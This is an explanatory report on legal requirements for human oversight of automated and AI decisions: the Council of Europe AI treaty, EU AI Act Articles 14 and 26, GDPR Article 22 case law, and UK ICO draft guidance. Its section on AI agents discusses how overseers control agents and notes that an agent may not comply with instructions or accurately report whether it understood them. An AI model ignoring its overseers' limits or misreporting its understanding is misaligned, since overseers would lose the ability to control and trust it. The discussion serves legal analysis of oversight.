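In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe's page on the treaty also lists the EU as the only party. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

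The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. They generally cannot make their own treaties on matters that the Union has fully harmonised, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the AI Act as having done that. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three required from member states, which will have to come from countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

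### What the older convention already requires

People in Europe can already bring human rights claims about AI, without waiting for the new treaty, under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe. The 1950 convention protects private life, free expression and fair hearings, forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of its rights, and requires an effective remedy before a national authority. Unlike the Framework Convention, it has a court. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals, and its judgments bind the states concerned.

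The Court has already applied the older convention to automated surveillance. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him and arrested him days later. He said the police had used facial recognition, but he couldn't prove it directly because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court accepted his account, partly because the government did not expressly deny it, and found violations of his rights to private life and free expression.

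Private companies can't be defendants at the European Court of Human Rights, but their conduct can lead to a case against a state. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had read an employee's messages. The employee won because Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life adequately.

The woman who wanted the car loan would have to take a similar route. She would first sue the bank in her own country, perhaps arguing that the software penalised her for taking parental leave, and appeal as far as the national system allowed. If she lost, she would have four months from the final decision to complain to the Court in Strasbourg that the state had failed to protect her from discrimination. Her greatest difficulty would be connecting the refusal to a right in the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not include a right to credit. Even if she won, the Court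 could order the state to compensate her but could not order the bank to lend her the money.

This route is slow and works only after harm is done. The new treaty would add duties that apply earlier, such as assessing risks and giving people enough information to contest a decision. It might also influence the Strasbourg judges, who often consult other treaties when they interpret the 1950 convention. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's principles can offer guidance as human rights standards develop. This is partly circular, because the treaty relies on human rights law to give its general duties content. But a judge deciding what "private life" requires of a scoring system would at least have a list of safeguards to consult.

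### Weak text or wide membership

When the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, a civil society organisation that had taken part in the drafting, told Reuters that negotiators had weakened it. She thought the duties were so broad and full of caveats that they would be hard to enforce. She also criticised the national security exemption and the lighter scrutiny of companies.

The treaty's wording strongly supports her argument. A government could join, list the laws it already has, leave companies to voluntary codes and decide that no use of AI calls for a ban. Other parties might object that this defeats the treaty's purpose, but they cannot use the treaty to take the dispute to an international court without that government's consent.

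The treaty lets governments choose whether to apply its specific obligations to companies because, according to its drafters, it had to suit very different legal systems. The Council of Europe's announcement, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), gave the same reason. Eleven states from outside the organisation joined the negotiations, including Japan, Mexico and the United States. The treaty also makes a concession to federal countries. Their central governments must comply, but they may reserve the right only to encourage action on matters that belong to their constituent states or provinces. The drafters explained that they wanted as many countries as possible to join. They also expected governments that exempt companies from the specific obligations to change their approach over time.

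So far, the treaty's flexibility has attracted signatures from outside Europe but created no obligations there. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed but not ratified. It is impossible to know whether they would have signed a stricter text. The delay also keeps other countries out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The World's First Binding Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* stresses that the treaty is open to countries beyond the Council of Europe, but those that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, and only after it enters into force.

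Two years is not unusually slow for such a treaty. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. It now has parties on several continents, which lends some support to the AI convention's drafters' decision to aim for wide membership. But countries had a more immediate reason to join the Budapest Convention, because it helps their police obtain evidence from abroad.

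A country outside the EU can ratify the treaty without adopting anything like the AI Act, so Commission president Ursula von der Leyen overstated the treaty's effect when, according to Eunews, she celebrated the signing by posting that the Act "goes global". Only the EU has declared that it will use the Act to apply the treaty to companies, so what "adequate" oversight means for a bank in the EU will depend mainly on the Act's rules.

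## The EU AI Act's duty to make human oversight effective

Those rules apply only to high-risk AI systems, the categories that the Act regulates most strictly short of a ban. The bank's scoring software is high-risk because Annex III, a list at the end of the Act, includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. The list also includes recruitment, exam marking, public benefits and some police work. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the postponed duties for listed systems will apply from 2 December 2027. Article 14, which contains the central oversight duty, uses the word "effectively", not "meaningful".

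### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A software company that sold the bank a system showing a score and a "confirm" button, with no way to enter a different result, would breach this duty even before a clerk used the system.

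Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as the provider intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph does not mention public trust. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider can't train a model on poor data and rely on clerks to catch the bad scores. Because oversight need only "aim" to reduce risk, one wrongful refusal doesn't prove a breach, but a measure that could not plausibly reduce any risk would be hard to call effective.

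Under paragraph 3, the measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, for instance by hiding the score until the clerk has recorded a provisional view. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee reread a sample of refusals. The provider may use either type or both, but must identify the measures before the system goes on the market.

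Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

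The wording on automation bias is weak. An overseer has to be able to "remain aware" of the bias, which does not ensure that they can resist it, and a provider might argue that a warning on the login screen is enough. The duty to provide a stop function also needs some interpretation outside factories and vehicles. For a credit-scoring system, stopping in a safe state presumably means that pending applications wait for a person instead of being refused.

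Article 14 lists only abilities and doesn't require anyone to use them. If a clerk can overrule every score but never does, the provider is not in breach. The article also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. It never mentions time, and the listed abilities are of little use without it.

### Two people to confirm an identification

Paragraph 5 adds a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices, gait or other bodily data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second officer who initials the first officer's conclusion without looking at the images does not meet this requirement. In Baum and Laux's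 terms, the rule is a gate, the only one that Article 14 makes compulsory.

EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. A company searching its camera footage for a suspected burglar would need two people to confirm a match, while the police in some countries might need only one.

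The police would still face other limits. Article 26 bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded material, and the European Commission says this restriction adds to Article 14. They also need authorisation from a court or a similar authority to use such a system to find a known suspect, and must request it within 48 hours of starting. Untargeted searches are illegal, and one of the Commission's examples is scanning everyone in footage of a square after a demonstration, without a specific suspect in mind.

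The camera's position can determine whether the two-person check applies. The Commission counts ceiling cameras in a metro station as remote, but not a ticket gate where passengers knowingly present their faces. It also excludes a scanner that checks visitors to a public event against a terrorism watchlist, if they have to stand in a marked zone and face the sensor. Someone wrongly matched by that scanner would not be entitled to a check by a second person under paragraph 5, although the consequences could be just as serious as for someone identified by a ceiling camera.

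### What the deployer must add

The bank, as a deployer, also has duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers most of what makes oversight meaningful. Competence and training provide knowledge, the article explicitly requires authority, and the provider should have built the means into the system. The list also omits time, but it would be hard to argue that a clerk with ninety seconds per file has the "necessary support".

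Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. When a listed system makes decisions about people or helps to make them, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. (Banks get a concession on monitoring, since complying with financial-services rules on internal governance counts as doing it.)

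How well a deployer can do all this depends on the provider's instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must at least describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs, along with the expected accuracy and the foreseeable risks. "When appropriate", they must also cover how the system performs for particular groups. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff to implement the measures the provider has indicated. If the provider writes only that a qualified person should review all outputs, the bank could train its clerks for a week and never teach them that the model is unreliable for people with two part-time jobs.

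The provider may also lack information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on recruitment tools built on other companies' general-purpose models. The Act holds the provider of the finished tool responsible for its compliance, but the supplier of the underlying model may not disclose enough for the provider to demonstrate that the tool complies. Punzi and colleagues argue that the employer may then struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully, and that this ultimately affects applicants.

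Some deployers also assume that oversight "is the vendor's job", which an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists as a misconception about Article 26.

### A CV-screening tool

In recruitment, for example, an overseer can have the power to override a system and still be unable to help most of the people it affects. Punzi and colleagues divide a typical screening process into five stages. The software extracts information such as jobs and qualifications from each CV, converts it into numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores each applicant, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

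Suppose a supermarket chain uses such a tool to fill 20 trainee manager posts. The chain receives 2,000 applications, and the recruiter sees the top 100. She can reject anyone on this shortlist. But the applicant in 640th place has five years of relevant experience, which the software missed because his CV was laid out in two columns. If the recruiter can't open files outside the shortlist, she can override the software for only 5% of the applicants, and he isn't one of them.

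The Act doesn't spell out what oversight of a CV-screening tool should look like. A reasonable application of Articles 13, 14 and 26 might be:

| Overseer's ability | What the provider builds or supplies | What the employer arranges | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Accuracy figures and known weaknesses; extracted information shown beside the original CV | Training on this tool; someone to check results over several months | Training records; faults that recruiters reported, and the response |
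| Stay aware of automation bias | An option to hide scores until the recruiter has recorded a view | Time to read CVs; blind readings of some low-ranked applications | Comparison of the blind readings with the ranking |
| Interpret | An explanation of what the score measures and what affected it | Guidance on how much weight to give it | Recruiters can explain a sample of decisions |
| Override | Access to every applicant; a way to change the ranking; no rejections before review | Written authority to disagree with the tool, without a penalty for doing so | Test cases; records of authority and available time; overrides that changed the outcome |
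| Stop | A pause that keeps applications open and holds back rejection emails | A named person who can use it; a manual procedure to replace the tool | A successful drill |

The evidence on overrides is the hardest to get right. Janssen (2026) points out in a technical report, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, that a basic log of a system's actions can't establish whether a human was able to intervene. It shows what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. An inspector would also need to know whether the person had authority at that moment and enough time to act. Suppose the supermarket's log shows that the recruiter confirmed a rejection at 9.14. To judge whether she could have prevented it, the inspector would need to know when the case reached her screen and whether her account allowed her to change the ranking that day.

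Janssen presents such records as necessary but not sufficient, since a company can keep incomplete or false ones. The argument is also untested. Janssen has designed an experiment to compare what expert panels can establish from different kinds of record, but the report contains no results.

A practical test would be more convincing than any log. The employer could submit a fictitious application that the tool is likely to misread, have a recruiter move it up the ranking, and check that it reaches the interview list. The rate of real overrides is harder to interpret, because if recruiters change only 1% of rankings, the tool may be very good or the recruiters may have stopped reading the CVs.

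### Why adding a human does not remove the duty

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the software company can't avoid these duties by pointing out that a recruiter always has the last word. A system's classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The law requires oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use that oversight to take a system out of the category. The draft gives the example of a ranking tool for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission considers the tool high-risk because its scores and rankings are still a primary input to the decision.

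This reading is sensible because, if human sign-off were enough to make a system low-risk, providers could avoid the duty to make oversight effective by promising any oversight, however poor. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to decisions with enough human involvement.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue the guidelines, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments until 23 July. In September, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page still referred readers to the draft, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The May draft also doesn't explain what "effectively" means in Article 14,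 because the Commission is leaving the requirements for high-risk systems to separate guidelines.

Some systems on the Annex III list do escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3), set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must be intended for at least one of four purposes:

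- to perform a narrow procedural task
- to improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is "proper human review"
- to prepare for an assessment.

In recruitment, the Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, or organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The draft calls the database task a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks, an error that a final version should correct. The database example is debatable because if the software misfiles a qualification, a recruiter searching for it won't find the applicant or know that anyone is missing.

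An exemption removes the duties in both Article 14 and Article 26. The provider makes the initial decision, and if it decides its system is exempt, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the documents, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Human involvement plays a limited part here, since it can help a provider show that a tool's task is procedural or preparatory. For tools that detect patterns in past decisions, the Commission interprets "proper" human review as meaningful and comprehensive review. But a system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance at work or economic situation. This appears to rule out an exemption for almost any tool that scores named job applicants, and for the bank's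 credit-scoring system.

### AI agents

Article 14 is easiest to apply to a system that produces one score or recommendation at a time. AI agents pursue a goal through a series of actions chosen along the way, often using other software. Suppose the supermarket replaces its screening tool with an agent that reads applications, questions applicants, books interviews and rejects people. With 2,000 applicants and ten actions for each, the agent takes 20,000 actions. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds approving each action would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

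This agent would be high-risk. The Commission would assess its linked components as one system, so the provider could not split the screening into small modules and claim that each one merely prepares for a decision. But many other agents would fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and finished the month at a loss. Annex III does not list running a vending machine, so the Act would not have required anyone to be able to oversee Claude effectively.

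If a provider advertises a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses. If the provider does properly exclude recruitment, but the supermarket uses the agent for recruitment anyway, the supermarket may take on a provider's duties.

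Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. Part of the problem is that an agent may fail without producing any single bad output that someone could catch. No single sale ruined the vending machine business, and an overseer who checked each sale separately might have approved most of them.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that overseers who only react to what an agent does have two bad options. Approving every action removes the independence that makes the agent useful. Reviewing its overall record is too coarse, because some harms become visible only after they have happened. They therefore propose doing much of the oversight in advance. Before the agent starts, the overseer gives it rules, limits and values, and specifies when it must refer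 a matter to a person. The agent then acts within those terms, and afterwards the overseer inspects the logs and its justifications for its choices, and revises the terms for the next run.

Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose agent answers messages and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She can't check every reply, but she might forbid the agent to discuss unpublished work and require it to pass on all questions from journalists. With a human assistant, she could leave much of this unsaid, because the assistant would pick up the group's norms and she could ask whether they had understood. Baum and colleagues think she can't rely on an agent to pick up the norms, or on its answer when she asks whether it has understood, so she has to make her expectations explicit.

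This can fail if she leaves out something important, the system translates her instructions badly, the agent does not comply with them, or she misses a problem when she inspects the results. Baum and colleagues still consider the approach "arguably in line with Article 14".

The article's wording partly supports them. It requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's autonomy, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. Step-by-step approval might even fail to meet the requirement that oversight be effective, because a recruiter who has clicked "approve" 20,000 times is unlikely to have considered each action carefully. Limits set in advance also fit paragraph 3. For example, the provider could build in a ban on contacting applicants' current employers, which would reduce a risk to applicants' privacy, as paragraph 2 requires.

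But advance limits are not enough by themselves. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", and approving a plan on Monday for an agent that runs until Friday doesn't obviously achieve that. Revising the limits between runs helps. Baum and Laux count advance limits as human involvement only if someone can revisit them during the system's life, and otherwise treat the limits as ordinary design. But paragraph 4 also requires that an overseer can override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and Baum and Laux point out that advance limits cannot change an individual decision.

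Paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider might argue that overriding single actions is not appropriate for an agent. That argument is reasonable for calendar entries but much less so for rejections, which may affect someone's livelihood. For remote biometric identification, unless the exception applies, paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, so advance approval is not enough.

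The supermarket would therefore need to combine advance limits with oversight while the agent runs. Baum and colleagues also recommend combining the two, with the advance limits determining when a person steps in. The agent could extract information from CVs and book interviews without asking. It would refer any CV it could not read to the recruiter, alert her if rejections rose sharply for one group, and stop on command without losing applications. It would also hold every rejection until she released it.

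If the agent selected 100 people for interview, the recruiter would have 1,900 rejections to review, far fewer than 20,000 actions but still a lot to read. She might look at ten and release the rest with one click. The system would have given her every ability on Article 14's list, but it would be hard to argue that she had taken part in the other 1,890 decisions.

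## When a human's part in a decision counts as meaningful

If the recruiter took no real part in those 1,890 rejections, the supermarket may also have a legal problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions that a computer takes alone. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, Article 22 depends on what somebody actually did before a decision reached the person it affects. It also applies to software that is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, or that isn't AI.

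### How Article 22 works

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the car loan example, the bank has made a decision about the applicant, and the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant one. The remaining question is whether the decision was solely automated.

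If it was, the bank may use it only in one of three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights.
- She has explicitly consented.

The conditions are stricter if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

"Necessary" means more than convenient. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without automatic sifting. The supermarket, with 2,000 applications for 20 posts, would have a weaker case that automatic sifting is necessary.

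A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must give the applicant at least the right to express her point of view, contest the decision, and have a person at the bank intervene. If the bank relies on a statute, the statute must contain suitable safeguards. Other articles of the GDPR entitle the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

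All these duties apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives the bank an incentive to have a clerk approve refusals. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 loans a year. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each refusal works about 28 hours a year, while one who spends ten minutes on each works nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a full-time job. If ten seconds were enough to escape Article 22, the bank could pay less than a week's wages a year to avoid having to justify using automation, explain its logic and reconsider refusals on request.

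Regulators have long rejected token human involvement. Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A year later, according to Data Protection Report (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

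The incentive is not entirely harmful, because a bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 may hire competent reviewers. But the rule has an awkward result for applicants. A bank that openly automates its refusals owes the woman information and a review if she asks for one. A bank whose clerk reads her file carefully, and still misunderstands it, owes her neither under Article 22. (Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of some decisions even where a person took part.)

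### When the score is already the decision

A lender can also buy its scores from another company, which then runs the automated system while the lender employs the person who nominally makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. If that was right, the applicant could not get a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had made no decision to explain and the lender did not know how the score worked.

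The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have left a gap in people's protection and made Article 22 easy to circumvent. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

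If the bank buys scores from an agency and refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, the agency has therefore made an automated decision and needs one of the three justifications. However, the Court did not define "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. An agency whose clients lend to a third of low scorers could argue that it has not made an automated decision.

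The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) extended the point to AI in general on the day of the ruling, under a headline that automated decisions "must not play a decisive role". Other authorities have since applied the Court's reasoning. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, Austria's data protection authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 in September 2025, after an energy supplier automatically rejected a customer because of the agency's assessment. The authority found that calculating and transmitting the risk indicators was a prohibited automated decision, and restricted the agency's processing.

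### What a real review involves

In SCHUFA's case, the lender's staff had little influence on the outcome because the score largely determined it. In an Amsterdam case, Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers over alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had effectively dismissed them. Uber replied that specialists in its own risk team investigated each case and that two of them had to agree. A lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021.

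The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view in April 2023 because it was not convinced that the employees' part had been much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and it had closed the drivers' accounts without hearing their side. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions about its drivers, including its use of profiles and fraud scores.

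The Uber ruling is important mainly because it put the burden of proof on the company. The drivers could not see what the risk team did, so Uber had to show that its reviewers had done something, and two names on a record were not enough to prove it.

Regulators found that Uber had made some decisions about drivers without human review. Its software had temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and had blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, after complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber was fined for making unlawful automated decisions and giving drivers too little information. The French regulator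 CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

Uber has appealed. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling for Reuters, reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber describes as usually brief. But even a brief suspension stops a driver's income from the app, and a later review doesn't restore the lost fares.

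The fullest judicial account of a proper review comes from a different area of law, the EU rules on passenger name records. These rules require airlines to hand over booking data, which national units automatically compare with databases and risk criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must individually review each match before the unit passes it on. In *Ligue des droits humains*, decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice noted that reviewers had rejected at least five out of six of the people that automated processing flagged in 2018 and 2019, so a unit that simply confirmed the matches would mostly have reported the wrong people.

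The Court therefore required states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in a relevant crime and whether the automated processing discriminated. Reviewers must document their work so that others can check whether it was lawful. Where appropriate, the police must prefer the result of the human review to the automated result. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human involvement, partly because a reviewer might be unable to find out why the system had flagged someone.

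That judgment describes what the clerk in the example lacks, which is criteria for disagreeing with a score. Without them, the clerk can only guess whether a score is wrong, however much authority the bank grants on paper. But the judgment does not interpret Article 22, and a bank can't assume that the same rules apply to lending.

### Explaining an automated refusal

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what to contest. In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered how much a company must explain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the agency's automated assessment found that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

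The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. One acceptable method might be to show how far different data would have changed the result. The woman who wanted the car loan, for example, could be told that she would have passed if her income had not dipped for five months last year, and she would then know that her parental leave had counted against her.

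If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. It can't refuse outright, as SCHUFA did.

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 after the company's software rejected credit card applications. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, records that no person had any input and that the system wrongly turned down applicants with good credit scores. However, according to the legal blog datenschutz notizen, the fine was for failing to give people meaningful information about the rejections. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 on similar grounds.

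Regulators may find it easier to punish companies for poor explanations than for poor reviews. A customer's question and the company's reply are both in writing, so a regulator can compare them. To show that a clerk's review wasn't meaningful, the regulator has to reconstruct what the clerk saw, knew and was free to do.

### The UK's change from a ban to safeguards

The UK kept the EU's wording after leaving the Union but has now replaced it. The new Articles 22A to 22D of its GDPR came into effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. (DUAA is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change.)

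Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Regulators had used this phrase to interpret the old law, and it is now in the statute. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, so a bank using such a score would have to look closely at what its clerk added to the decision.

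The bigger change is to the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO, as quoted by Inside Privacy, describes a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK bank may now refuse loans automatically without obtaining explicit consent or showing that automation was necessary for a contract. A decision that uses sensitive data still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or a law. This could affect the loan applicant if the software inferred a pregnancy from her maternity pay, since pregnancy is information about health. An organisation also can't base an automated decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the legislation approves in advance.

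The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires four safeguards for any solely automated significant decision based on personal data. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. This improves in one respect on Article 22 of the EU version, whose list of safeguards doesn't include information about the individual decision. A UK applicant should receive, without asking, the explanation that an EU applicant can request.

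The change has also given UK companies less reason to use nominal reviewers, because they no longer have to justify automating a decision when they admit to doing so. They can still save money by claiming that a clerk took part, since the safeguards then don't apply. But people have lost some protection. Under the ban, a company that automated without justification was in breach even if nobody complained. Now that people have a right of challenge instead, much depends on whether the person who was refused has the time and confidence to object.

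Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to raise the standard or accept a kind of review that regulators now regard as token.

### The ICO's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. Its central chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), sets out what a reviewer should do or have:

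- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, because a decision that nobody checked has no human involvement, even if someone checked others carefully. Sampling, as the Global Privacy Assembly suggested, can reveal faults in a system, but the new articles still apply to the unchecked decisions.

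Designing or configuring a system that evaluates people does not count as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. A bank's managers therefore do not decide an application by setting the pass mark. Typing the applicant's details into the system doesn't count either. The ICO does accept that a person made the decision when a machine only applies a simple rule, such as rejecting payment cards that a shop has decided not to take.

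Human review that happens only on request comes too late to count as meaningful involvement in a decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank uses a profile to decide automatically whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO calls this solely automated. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which happens before the decision takes effect, from human intervention, which the person affected can demand afterwards. Intervention must be just as genuine as involvement, so the reviewer must see the original data, consider any new evidence from the person affected and be able to reverse the outcome.

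The ICO suggests that an applicant refused a loan may need to know what data the bank used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The period could matter most to the woman in the example, because it would show whether her months of leave were included. If she challenges the refusal, the bank must respond without undue delay and within a month, or three months if her case is complex, by which time she may have borrowed from someone else or lost the car.

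The ICO's guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and in mid-November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. A court might eventually set a lower standard than the ICO has, although the ICO's criteria differ little from those the European authorities have used since 2018.

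In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The change does not seem to have taken effect, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still describes Article 22 as restricting these decisions as of October 2026.

### Employers who thought a person was deciding

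The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, which gives evidence on how employers use reviewers, with its draft guidance. ICO staff talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards required by law.

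The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study in which a tool labels candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a trained manager with access to all the answers made the final click.

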